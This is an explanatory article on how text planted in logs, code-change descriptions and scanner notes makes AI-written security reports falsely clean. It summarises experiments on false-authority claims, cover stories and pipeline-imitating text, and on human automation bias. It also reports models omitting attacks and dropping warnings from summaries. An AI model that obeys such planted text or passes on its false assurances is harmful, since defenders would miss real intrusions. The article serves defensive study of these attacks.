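# How planted text can make AI-written security reports falsely clean, and why people approve them

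## How an AI pipeline writes a security report and where outsiders' text enters

Organisations log what happens on their computers, and someone has to check those logs for signs of intrusion. In a large organisation, this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that also monitors alerts and responds to intrusions. In a small one, it may fall to an administrator with other duties. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so the work starts with triage, a first sorting of alerts into those to investigate and those to close, and ends with a written account of the case. Software developers do similar work when they review a proposed change to a program or the output of a tool that scans code for flaws.

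Language models, AI systems that read and produce text, now do part of this work. *OpenSec* (2026) cites a count of more than 50 start-ups building AI agents for SOCs in 2025. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) cites an industry estimate that one in seven proposed code changes involved an AI review by late 2025.

The reporting model is the language model that turns logs, alerts, code or scan results into a verdict, summary or report. A finding is a record of one security problem, with its evidence and severity. A clean report states or implies that no serious problem turned up. It is falsely clean if the system, event or file it covers does have a serious problem. Some falsely clean reports are plain mistakes, but others can result from planted text, which is words that an outsider adds to the model's input to change what the model writes.

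### From raw records to a draft report

An invented company of forty people sells bicycle parts online. It has one IT manager and no security operations center (SOC). Every Monday, a reporting model reads the past week's logs and writes a one-page summary, which the IT manager signs and files for the company's insurer. One week, an outsider breaks into the web shop through a flaw in its order-tracking page and copies the customer database.

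The pipeline begins with collection, when the shop's server writes a log line for every request it receives. The server supplies the time, but the address of the page requested and any text typed into a form come from the sender, and the server stores them as sent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists requested addresses, attempted usernames and domain look-ups among the log fields that an attacker fills in. The attacker it describes only needs to send traffic to a public website, and has no password, no access inside the network and no way to alter a log afterwards.

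Cloud services give outsiders more opportunity to insert text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever creates or requests a stored file chooses the name that goes into the log. The provider then passes that name on to every later reader. Investigators need to know exactly what arrived, so the provider is right to do this and can't solve the problem by leaving outsiders' text out of the log.

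The contributor who proposes a code change also writes its title, its description and the notes attached to each saved step, and Alexopoulos and colleagues note that automated reviewers read all of this alongside the code. Scan results come from a more trustworthy source, a tool the defender chose, but Liu and Gao (2026) observe in *Trusting the Tool* that a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it) sometimes reports a safeguard that does not exist. The inputs also include support tickets, chat messages and wiki pages, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations.

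A week of logs is often more than a model can usefully read at once, so software selects which parts to give it. The usual method is retrieval, which Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes in two stages. Software first turns the logs into excerpts and stores them in a searchable database. When someone asks a question, it fetches the excerpts that best match the question and gives the model only those. For the bicycle company, the selection may leave out the excerpts that record the theft, and it may also include excerpts that contain the intruder's words. The second problem is quite likely, because a question about suspicious activity tends to retrieve the attacker's own traffic.

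Emerging Evaluations Project argues that small firms have particular reason to worry. Their networks are quiet, so a planted line competes with fewer others for the model's attention, and they have fewer analysts to recheck anything. The group's test counted an attack as successful when the attacker's contact address appeared in the summary. That is evidence that outside text can steer a log summary, but only indirect evidence that it can make a report falsely clean.

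In newer systems, the model selects some of the data itself. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, an agent they built for a large university's security operations center. An analyst gives the agent a ticket number, and it fetches the ticket, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses with outside reputation services, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. Each search depends on what the last one returned, so text the agent reads early can affect what it looks for later.

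The model then writes the verdict or summary. It receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the selected excerpts together as text, and at this step it tends to lose provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and who could have written it. Banstola and colleagues describe a case in which no attacker had planted anything. An alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background documentation for the detection rule. The agent's draft presented that malware as though it had been found on the machine in question, although nothing connected the two. The mistake produced a false alarm, but the same confusion could have produced a clean report if the stray text had been reassuring.

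A summary can mislead without saying anything false. Pandey and Bhujang count an attack on a summary as successful if the summary omits or downplays the intrusion, even if it never uses the word "benign".

Finally, software assembles the model's output into a report. The summariser in *The blind sentinel* had to give a status of green or red followed by one paragraph, and the bicycle company's template is much the same. The university agent's drafts were fuller, with an assessment, recommendations and an evidence section. The surrounding software took the screenshots in the evidence section from the original sources, so at least that part was not reworded by the model.

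### Indirect prompt injection

People have always been able to lie in a log entry, but a language model reading the entry can also follow it as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which a model follows planted text as an instruction although the text arrived as data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper showed that a third party could place instructions in material the model would later fetch for someone else, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own applications.

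Their list of harms included wrong summaries from the start. They warned that users may rely too heavily on a summary, especially when the underlying material is long or hard to verify, and security logs are usually both.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes the mechanism as data promoted into authority. In a small experiment, he asked two AI assistants to work through an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem that a human reader could not see, along with some odder requests. Both assistants ignored the odd requests but solved the sixth problem, one of them just after stating that it treated embedded notes as content and not as instructions. Howard ran each condition once per assistant, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. It does suggest that a model can ignore a document's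 conspicuous orders and still do extra work that the document adds.

Pandey and Bhujang argue that logs favour the attacker more than web pages do. An attacker who plants text on a web page has to hope that the victim's model will fetch that page, but defenders record hostile traffic by design, so the attacker's text reaches the logs without extra effort. A single request can carry both the break-in attempt and the text meant to hide it.

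### Three routes to a falsely clean report

In the most familiar kind of attack, the planted text contains an instruction and the model follows it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on an assistant in a security operations center (SOC). The attacker has no direct access to the SOC's systems or the model, but can plant an instruction in content the assistant will read. The assistant then recommends a lower severity, fails to escalate an incident, or relabels malicious activity as benign. At the bicycle company, the intruder's requests would contain an instruction for whatever software reads the log, and Monday's summary would omit the break-in.

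Planted text can also work without giving the model an order. A false assurance claims that something is safe, approved or already checked, and the model writes as if the claim were true. Alexopoulos and colleagues argue that such text exploits the framing effect, the tendency of presentation to override substance in a judgement, rather than hijacking the model's instructions. Liu and Gao gave models code to audit along with fabricated analyser notes. Notes claiming that a missing safeguard was present shifted the models' verdicts more than false alarms did, and the models disputed them less often. The notes imitated a mistaken tool rather than an intruder, but a model writing a report has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

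Orders and assurances can overlap. One class of planted text in Pandey and Bhujang's study combined a false claim of authority with a request. The distinction still matters for defence, because a filter that looks for commands may miss text phrased as a statement of fact.

In the remaining route, the model refuses to process the material or fails to read part of it, and the software records the gap as "nothing found", so the report is falsely clean even though the model stated nothing false. Greshake and colleagues listed attacks that aim to leave a model unable to produce anything useful, and the survey of network and IT operations names repeated refusal as one way a correct response comes too late. In most settings a user would notice that the model had stopped working, but someone reading a weekly security report may take an empty list of findings as good news.

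An AI model can dismiss real attacks when its searches return nothing, even when nobody has planted text to mislead it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on triaging alerts by searching stored logs, using five common ways of organising the model's reasoning. With one of them, in which each search result guides the next step, the model dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches had returned no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search had returned something. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The study recorded searches that the server rejected separately from searches that ran and matched nothing. A reporting pipeline that does not make this distinction will print the same reassuring line for both.

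### The person who signs

On Monday the bicycle company's summary arrives with a green status. It mentions the usual background of automated scanning and lists no findings. The IT manager reads it between two other jobs, recalls no outage or complaint that week, signs it and sends the copy to the insurer. Nobody looks at the order-tracking page. Any of the three routes could have produced this summary, and it would have looked the same to him.

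The IT manager showed what human-factors researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. According to Liu and Gao's summary of the literature, this bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on the aid's advice when the advice is wrong. The IT manager made an omission error. He would have made a commission error if his antivirus program had raised an alert about the web server and he had closed it because the summary recommended doing so. Liu and Gao also apply the idea to language models, comparing a model that accepts a scanner's guarantee without looking at the code to the human user. The same lapse can therefore happen twice in one pipeline, once in the model and once in the person reading its report.

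Reviewers do not always approve an AI's draft unchanged. Banstola and colleagues compared 108 of their agent's drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts eventually filed. The analysts reused all or part of the draft's text in 98 cases, and word for word in 35, but agreed with its verdict in only 72. In 26 cases they deleted the agent's stated uncertainty. They often had good reason, because they knew things about the campus network that the agent could not look up. But that uncertainty was sometimes the only sign of a gap in the evidence, and the next reader of the ticket would not have seen it. The study covered one university, and the analysts chose which tickets to bring to the agent.

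### Names in use, and two neighbouring problems

"Report-generation poisoning" describes the subject but is not an established term; a web search found no published work that uses it. Researchers use several narrower names. Pandey and Bhujang use the term "log-substrate prompt injection", which describes where the text enters. Alexopoulos and colleagues use "contextual-bias injection", which describes how the text works, by framing, and covers the descriptions that accompany code changes. The survey of network and IT operations uses "telemetry manipulation", where telemetry is the stream of events and measurements that systems emit. *OpenSec* uses "adversarial evidence".

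These literatures only partly overlap with the problem of falsely clean reports. *OpenSec* is mostly about the opposite error, in which an agent takes drastic containment measures that the evidence does not justify. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that crafted requests planted misleading telemetry, which led operations agents to compromise the systems they managed. The entry point is the one described above, but the harm came from a wrong action rather than a falsely clean report.

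"Poisoning" can also mean corrupting a model's training data, which is a different attack. *Understanding LLM Poisoning* (Mukherjee, 2025) says that prompt injection happens while the model is in use, whereas poisoning corrupts the model itself. OWASP, a security foundation, also lists *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* separately from prompt injection in its list of risks. But the term is often used more loosely. Mukherjee counts tampering with retrieval sources as poisoning, and Emerging Evaluations Project's *Research index* files its log study, a clear case of indirect prompt injection, under "RAG poisoning". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for the retrieval method described earlier.

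Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks more finely, from those that take effect within a single run of the model to those that sit in its weights or training data. Attacks that write to an agent's long-term memory and surface weeks later fall in between. These attacks need different remedies. Replacing the model may fix poisoned training data, but it doesn't remove text an intruder left in last week's log. If the system reuses its old summaries as background, deleting the log entry may not be enough either.

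A report can also be falsely clean because the model made a mistake without any planted text, and such mistakes can be common. Tsegai and colleagues planted no text when they replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack. They drew 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them related to the attack. The best of the five approaches dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. Nearly all of those alerts came from an attacker's preliminary probing of websites, so the figures may not carry over to later stages of an intrusion. The figures also depend heavily on how the pipeline organises the work. With the same model, a design that made a separate agent challenge each proposed verdict and demanded stronger evidence before closing an alert missed 3.1%. A falsely clean report is therefore weak evidence of an attack on the reporting model. To attribute one to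 planted text, an investigator needs to know what the same model would have written about the same material with the planted text removed.

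## Why a falsely clean report is hard to notice

An investigator makes that comparison only after something has cast doubt on a report, and a falsely clean report gives its reader little to doubt. The theoretical case for expecting trouble consists of four claims:

- Current models have no dependable boundary between instructions and data.
- A summary drops provenance, so an attacker's claim can reappear in the report's own voice.
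- A reader can check a reported problem at the place it names, but "no critical issues" names no place.
- Human review adds protection only if the reviewer looks at evidence that the model did not filter.

All four are broadly right, although most need narrowing.

### Instructions and data

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem before. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a form and the database executes it as a command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which sets the query's structure before adding the visitor's text, so the database cannot treat that text as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix.

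A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the earlier ones, and it processes the operator's instructions and the attacker's log line alike as earlier tokens. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but David C regards these measures as added to a technology that lacks the distinction. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on that party's behalf.

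*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar. Software can use SQL's formal grammar to tell where a command ends and a value begins, but ordinary language has no formal grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether language models internally distinguish text by its source. Chat systems label each stretch of text as coming from, for example, the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the label from a model's internal activity, using the same web text under every label so that the classifiers could not rely on content. In a conversation about gardening, tested on one open model, the passages of reasoning scored 85% as reasoning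 with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as the user's words. The model's internal activity reflected how the text sounded and almost nothing about its label. This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

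There is also an attempt at a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider the best possible classifier for telling trusted from untrusted text inside a model. If the two kinds are equally common, its error rate is:

½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two kinds of text are in the model's internal representation, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier gets the source wrong 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only at a TV of 1.

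The proof is limited in two ways. First, the overlap is obvious for single words, since a word gets the same initial representation whoever wrote it, but Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for words in context instead of proving it. Second, their main result concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, and it allows those decisions to depend on what the outside text means. It does not address summaries that change because the log contains a false claim.

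The claim therefore seems sound for current models, but not for every possible model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states it at about the right strength. It describes separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem, and most present approaches as best-effort heuristics.

Even if a reporting model never followed instructions in the text it reads, it could still report a false assurance from that text as fact. The usual remedy, which David C recommends, is to use conventional software to limit what an AI system can do. Such limits might stop a hijacked assistant from sending money or deleting files, but they help less with a reporting model, which can do harm without any such powers. Pandey and Bhujang assumed an analyst model that could not run commands, call tools or delete evidence, because a wrong summary is enough to delay a response.

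### Losing track of who made a claim

Suppose the bicycle company's intruder plants a false assurance that the traffic was approved. A careful summary would attribute that claim to the sender. A shorter one would leave out the source and describe the traffic as approved, and the IT manager would take this for the model's own conclusion. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this loss of the source "provenance loss". Rereading the summary will not reveal who made the claim, because that information is no longer in it.

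In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured the effect with no attacker present. He took claims that an action was authorised, marked them as unverified, and passed them through ordinary summarisers and through memory tools, which shorten notes for later use. The summarisers dropped the warning in 10–13% of outputs. The memory tools dropped it in 36–90%, depending on the model. Hu then sent 40 risky requests through a summariser, a memory tool and a third model that had to approve or refuse each one. With the warning intact, the third model approved at most 5% of the requests. After the summariser and memory tool had processed the text, it approved 57–81%, depending on the model used.

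A more faithful summariser preserved the wording of the warning 98% of the time, up from 59%, but approvals stayed at 43–48%, so keeping the words somewhere in the text is evidently not enough to bring approvals down.

These were requests for permission, not security logs, and most of the models were small. The results also suggest that a single summary usually keeps the warning, and that the larger losses come when one model's output is passed to another. There is also some evidence that single answers are sometimes poorly sourced. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), journalists checked more than 3,000 AI answers about the news and found that 31% had serious problems with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution.

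A summary doesn't have to lose its sources. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summariser that stores the exact source passages behind each sentence and drops any sentence whose pointers to those passages fail. A pointer gives the reader a short passage to check, though the passage may not support the sentence. This works best for sentences about something in the material. There may be no passage to point to for a claim that nothing was wrong.

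### Nothing to check

People tend to find and correct a model's false alarms because they know where to look. If Monday's summary reports a break-in through the order-tracking page, the IT manager can check that page's log. If it reports no critical issues, he can check only by repeating the search. Problems the model misses may therefore stay hidden until the damage appears, and a firm that judges its reporting model by the mistakes it has noticed will probably overestimate the model's accuracy.

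*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes a general version of this asymmetry. One failure shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because a failure may not have happened yet. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password was safe. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophy of science to argue, similarly, that security claims improve through counterexamples.

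A clean report is somewhat easier to verify than the claim in Herley's password example. His argument depends on an open-ended future, but the weekly report covers a log that has already closed, so someone with enough time could read every line. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* accepts negative claims about software, such as the absence of specific weaknesses, as long as people can evaluate them and evidence supports them. A report could meet the same standard by stating the search terms, the log and the dates covered, so that anyone could repeat the search. The difficulty comes from the vague wording of most clean reports and the effort needed to check them, not from negative statements as such.

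Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the log fields that support a benign verdict. This would show the reader which fields to check, but the reader also needs to know who filled them in. If the attacker did, the citation only makes a false verdict look supported by evidence.

### What the reviewer adds

Organisations often respond to these worries by having a person approve the report. The chance that a falsely clean report still gets through is:

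**P(false report approved) = P(model writes it) × P(reviewer approves it, given that it was written)**

This rule for the chance that two events both happen is always true. The mistake is to use an error rate from a separate test as the second term. Suppose a firm finds that its model misses 5% of serious problems, and that its reviewer, working alone from raw logs, misses 10%. (Both figures are invented.) Multiplying them gives 0.5%. But if the reviewer normally reads only the model's summary, he never sees the evidence that would have alerted him, and he will approve nearly every falsely clean report. The second term is then close to 100%, and the real figure is close to 5%, ten times the estimate.

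Even a reviewer who sees the raw evidence may fail on the same cases as the machine. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this for breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. In its illustrative figures, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Of the cancers the software misses, readers also miss 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones.

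These figures imply that the software misses 10.4% of all cancers and the readers miss 18.9%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same cancer in about 2.0% of cases. Calculating the easy and difficult cases separately gives 4.8%, more than twice as many, because a large share of the software's misses are difficult cases, which people are also more likely to miss. In security, the model and a human reviewer may also fail together because a false assurance that misleads the model could mislead a person who reads the same log line.

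Reviewers can sometimes catch a falsely clean report without the unfiltered evidence, because they know things that were never in the model's input, as the university analysts did about their campus network. An IT manager who knows that nobody arranged a security test that week could reject a false claim that suspicious activity was a test, without opening a log. But such knowledge is incomplete, and it would not help with an intrusion that left no trace outside the logs.

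AI Now, a research institute that advises against using AI agents in cyber defence, argues that human oversight is not enough where people are busy and prone to automation bias. The institute demonstrated a different failure, in which an agent asked to check a code base ran an attacker's commands. The demonstration therefore does not show how often people approve bad reports.

### A thousand reports

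This example, in which every input is an assumption, shows how little a reviewer might notice. An organisation produces 1,000 reports, 20 of which cover a system with a serious problem. The model normally catches 95% of those problems and never raises a false alarm. Attackers then plant text in all 20 cases and suppress 68% of the detections. Pandey and Bhujang measured that rate for one kind of planted text on single log entries, with no defences in place.

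Without planted text, the model catches 19 problems and misses one, so it produces 981 clean reports, 980 of them correct. With planted text, it also misses about 13 of the 19 problems it would have caught, for a total of about 14 missed.

| | No planted text | Planted text in all 20 cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems caught | 19 | about 6 |
| Problems missed | 1 | about 14 |
| Clean reports | 981 | about 994 |
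| Share of clean reports that are false | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Approving every clean report is right | 99.9% | 98.6% |

The chance that a system with a clean report has a serious problem has risen fourteenfold, yet someone who approves every such system is still right 98.6% of the time. Someone who approved all 1,000 systems without using a model would be right 98% of the time, because 980 of them had no serious problem. A clean report used to lower the chance of a serious problem from 2% to 0.1%, but now lowers it only to 1.4%, so it has lost most of its value as evidence.

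Reviewers would learn little from their own records. If errors are independent, someone who approves 50 clean reports, roughly a year's work at one a week, has a 95% chance of making no mistake when nobody plants text and about a 49% chance when attackers do. Even if every missed problem came to light at once, about half of the reviewers under attack would finish the year with a perfect record. The number of findings is a better clue, because it falls from 19 to about 6 per 1,000 reports. A large SOC might notice the drop, although a quiet month could look the same. The bicycle company would need about 19 years to accumulate 1,000 weekly reports.

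People therefore learn from experience to trust the tool, which need not mean they are lazy. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, use the term "normative reliance" for a reasonable response to a tool that is usually right. Users correctly learn that when the tool flags nothing there is probably nothing to find, so they search less. They may also start to need stronger evidence before reporting a problem the tool hasn't flagged. Both changes make them more likely to miss what the tool misses. People can show these effects even when they distrust the tool, so warning reviewers against complacency may be of limited help.

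### Whether attackers could manage it

The example may overstate what attackers can do. An intruder seldom knows whether a model reads the log, which model it is, or what instructions it has. He rarely sees the finished report either, so he can't easily learn what worked. David C expects that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that defenders who watch for failed tool calls could spot the early attempts. Blunt orders suppressed no detections in Pandey and Bhujang's test of log classification, and some planted text has backfired in experiments on code review. A person who finds log text plainly meant for a machine also has good reason to investigate, so a clumsy attempt could expose an intruder who would otherwise have gone unnoticed among the background scanning.

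This is a serious objection. If attackers planted text in only 2 of the 20 cases, with the same success rate, the model would miss about 2.3 problems, and 0.23% of clean reports would be false. That is a little more than double the normal rate, rather than fourteen times the normal rate.

An attacker who does not know the pipeline may still succeed. The attacker in Pandey and Bhujang's study did not know the model's exact instructions either. An attempt also takes little extra effort when the log will record the intruder's requests anyway. Planted text can only make a reviewer suspicious if they see it, so when they read only the summary, a clumsy attempt that happens to work may be as hard to notice as a skilful one.

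The size of the risk depends on how often intruders try to plant text, how often that text changes a report in a realistic pipeline, and how often reviewers then approve the report. These rates have to be measured, and laboratory measurements may not carry over directly to practice. Strigini and colleagues note that a trial of the screening software used a far higher proportion of cancers than the under 1% in the screened population, to keep the trial reasonably short, and that this could affect how readers performed. Tests of security reviewers face the same difficulty, because someone who finds a problem in every third report may search harder than the IT manager does in routine work.

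## Experiments on models that summarise logs and alerts

Most experiments so far have measured how often planted text changes what a reporting model writes. Their main results range from 0% to above 80%, partly because researchers count different things. Some count malicious logs that the model labels benign, others count summaries that repeat an attacker's contact address, and several count commands that an agent carries out. Only some of these outcomes make a report falsely clean.

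### One model and three tasks

Pandey and Bhujang ran the experiment closest to the problem of falsely clean reports. They tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 program-generated log entries per condition. Of these, 120 recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database or run commands on a server, and 80 were harmless. The researchers planted text in every malicious entry and in none of the harmless ones. The model then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. In the undefended version, it received the raw log and a one-line description of its role, with no warning that the log might contain instructions.

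The experiments tested four kinds of planted text. The first directly ordered the model to disregard its instructions, and the second gave the same order in text made to look encoded. The third falsely claimed authority and was written as a message from the defender's own security staff. The fourth imitated the pipeline's structure, so that the attacker's words looked like output from the system itself.

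| Kind of planted text | Malicious log labelled benign | Summary distorted | Inaction recommended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blunt order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Disguised order | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the pipeline's structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |

The 68% is 82 of the 120 malicious logs, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang's explanation is that the model still detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight because someone in authority appeared to have cleared the entry.

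The failure of blunt orders contradicts earlier work. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator of a log-reading model, calibrated to published results on prompt injection. It predicted that blunt orders would make the model label 92% of malicious logs benign, but the real model labelled none of them benign. Older success rates may be a poor guide to newer models. A security team that tests its pipeline only with blunt orders will probably overestimate the pipeline's safety.

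The study reports no run on malicious logs without planted text, so it doesn't directly show how many attacks the model would have missed anyway. The model labelled none of the malicious logs benign when they contained a blunt or disguised order, which suggests that it would seldom have missed these attacks in unaltered logs. But an obvious order may have made a log look more suspicious, so this evidence is weaker than a run on unaltered logs would have been.

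### A benign label and an omitted attack

The suppression rate is the share of truly malicious items that the model labels benign. For summaries of logs that imitated the pipeline's structure, Pandey and Bhujang report a suppression rate of zero alongside the 96% success rate. The success rate counts summaries that omitted or softened the attack, accepted the planted instruction, or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. About 115 of the 120 summaries did at least one of these, but none counted as labelling the log benign.

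Pandey and Bhujang point out that an automated check that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures. At the bicycle company, such a check would pass a summary that described the theft as unusual traffic to the order-tracking page, or one that didn't mention the page.

However, the paper's example does not fit its table. The example is a summary of an obvious database attack that describes the traffic as routine and adds that it "has been classified as benign". This looks like suppression, but the table gives a suppression rate of zero for this kind of planted text under all four levels of defence. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The scoring program may have detected the label only in a fixed format and missed the same word in a sentence, or the example may have come from a run outside the table. The zero may therefore be unreliable, but the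 96% is less affected because it includes benign conclusions as well as omissions.

A bigger limitation is that the 96% figure counts omitted and softened attacks together. The difference matters because a report gives the reader something to ask about only if it mentions the attack, even in softened terms.

Pandey and Bhujang think summaries are more vulnerable than labels because the model has more choices to make about which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt. The scoring could explain part of the gap but probably isn't the main reason. A summary failed if it softened the attack, while a classification failed only if it labelled the logs benign. But in every classification condition, the model gave malicious logs a milder label short of benign in under 8% of cases. Adding those cases to the 17% labelled benign would bring the total to about 25%, far below the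 96% for summaries.

Each of these summaries also covered only one log entry. A weekly report covers thousands, and the planted text has no effect unless it reaches the model.

### Whether the model sees the planted text

The Emerging Evaluations Project tested this with a retrieval pipeline, which passes only selected excerpts to the model. The group ran five open models, all small enough for local hardware, under nine conditions that varied the number of logs and the form of the planted entries. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%.

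Most of the successes came from small batches. The published percentages imply 324 successes in 750 runs with ten logs (43%) and 38 in 1,500 runs with 50 or 100 logs (2.5%). Success rates in the ten-log conditions ranged from 13.6% to 60.4%. One of the six larger-batch conditions reached 14.0%, mostly because of a single model, and the other five stayed at or below 1.2%.

Planted text can change a summary only if retrieval selects it, so:

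**P(summary changed) = P(planted text retrieved) × P(summary changed, given retrieval)**

The project's first round of tests recorded only whether the attack succeeded, so a failure could mean either that the model resisted the planted text or that it never received it. In the second round, the group also recorded what the software retrieved. In two of the larger-batch conditions, the software never retrieved the planted entry, so the 0% success rates there are not evidence that the models would have resisted it. In three others, the software retrieved the entry every time, yet the attack succeeded in 0%, 0% and 1.2% of runs, so the models also ignored planted text that they did receive. The group suggests that a planted entry is less prominent among many others.

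Investigators can't rely on a large log for protection. If they filter a month of records down to one address on one evening, they have a small batch again, and it is likely to include the attacker's own traffic.

The attacks' average success rates ranged from 2.4% against Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% against Qwen 2.5 7B. Phi-3 Mini is not necessarily the safest choice, because a model can resist planted instructions by following all instructions poorly, including the analyst's. The experiment did not measure the quality of the summaries.

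The main weakness of these results as evidence about falsely clean reports is that an attack counted as successful if the summary merely repeated the attacker's contact address. The group quotes two successful outputs, and both warn of a critical anomaly before telling the reader to contact the attacker. Such a report would send the IT manager to the wrong person, but he would still know that something had happened. The write-up does not report what share of attacked summaries carried a green status, which would have measured false cleanliness directly.

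### Newer models and plausible stories

gpt-4o-mini and the five open models are well behind current systems. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Conventional detection software raised alerts, and the model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. It could close the alert as benign or let it go to an analyst. Canale told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, so even his simplest setup had some defence.

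Even before Canale planted any text, the models removed some attacks from the analysts' queue by closing every alert for them. Of the 39 attacks that the detection software found in the main test, Gemini 4 removed 12 (31%) and flash-lite removed 17 (44%). But the models also cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three. Canale counts removed attacks separately from closed alerts because an attack can raise several alerts. Flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, but some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

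None of the models' answers cited an event that was missing from the material, so a reviewer who checked only that the cited records existed would have found nothing wrong with the mistaken verdicts.

Text resembling an instruction had almost no effect. When Canale compared the same cases with and without it, the text caused flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. He then tested an automated attacker that could see the verdict and try again. Of the cases flash-lite had kept open, the attacker got the model to close 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. With Gemini 4, the figure was 17% on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise it.

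The successful texts were cover stories, which made the activity look authorised or routine. Telling the model to treat log text as data does little against such false assurances. *ALIBI* (2026) tested the same approach on models that analyse suspicious programs, using planted text that gives a coherent account of why a program is legitimate without contesting the model's instructions.

The first-attempt figures are probably more realistic, since an intruder rarely sees the verdict. The numbers are too small (about 6 of 27 cases for flash-lite and 4 of 24 for Gemini 4) to show that the newer model is harder to mislead on a first try. But they are enough to show that a current model can ignore almost all orders and still be misled by some false assurances.

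Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report much higher rates. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text, and measured an average success rate of 83.4% without defences. That average combines attacks with four aims: concealing activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. It therefore isn't a rate of falsely clean reports and can't be compared directly with Pandey and Bhujang's 68% or Canale's 17%. Planted text might get a model to invent an alarm much more easily than to dismiss a real one.

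### Products in use

The security company Tenable (2025) found the problem in a product already in use, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps people manage cloud services and could summarise log entries. Tenable showed that an outsider could plant text in a log through an ordinary request, and that the assistant would act on it when a user asked for an explanation. The user had to open an extra panel to read the full entry, including the planted text. Google has since patched the weakness, according to SecurityWeek.

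This was a demonstration by researchers, so it gives no success rate, and Tenable was concerned with data theft and similar harms rather than hidden intrusions. It does show that an outsider's request could reach a commercial log summary outside the laboratory. It also shows how an interface can hide evidence of an attack that is still in the log.

Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a broader test on a real enterprise pipeline. He recorded which pieces of attacker-written text survived storage in a production log system, then checked whether they reached and influenced the AI agents that read it. The harms he lists include suppressed detections and "denial of analysis", where the agent cannot reach any conclusion. Both could produce a falsely clean report if the surrounding software treats a missing detection or conclusion as a sign that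 nothing is wrong. The published abstract gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that a real pipeline can carry planted text to a model, but it can't be used to estimate how often that text changes a report.

### Unauthorised actions

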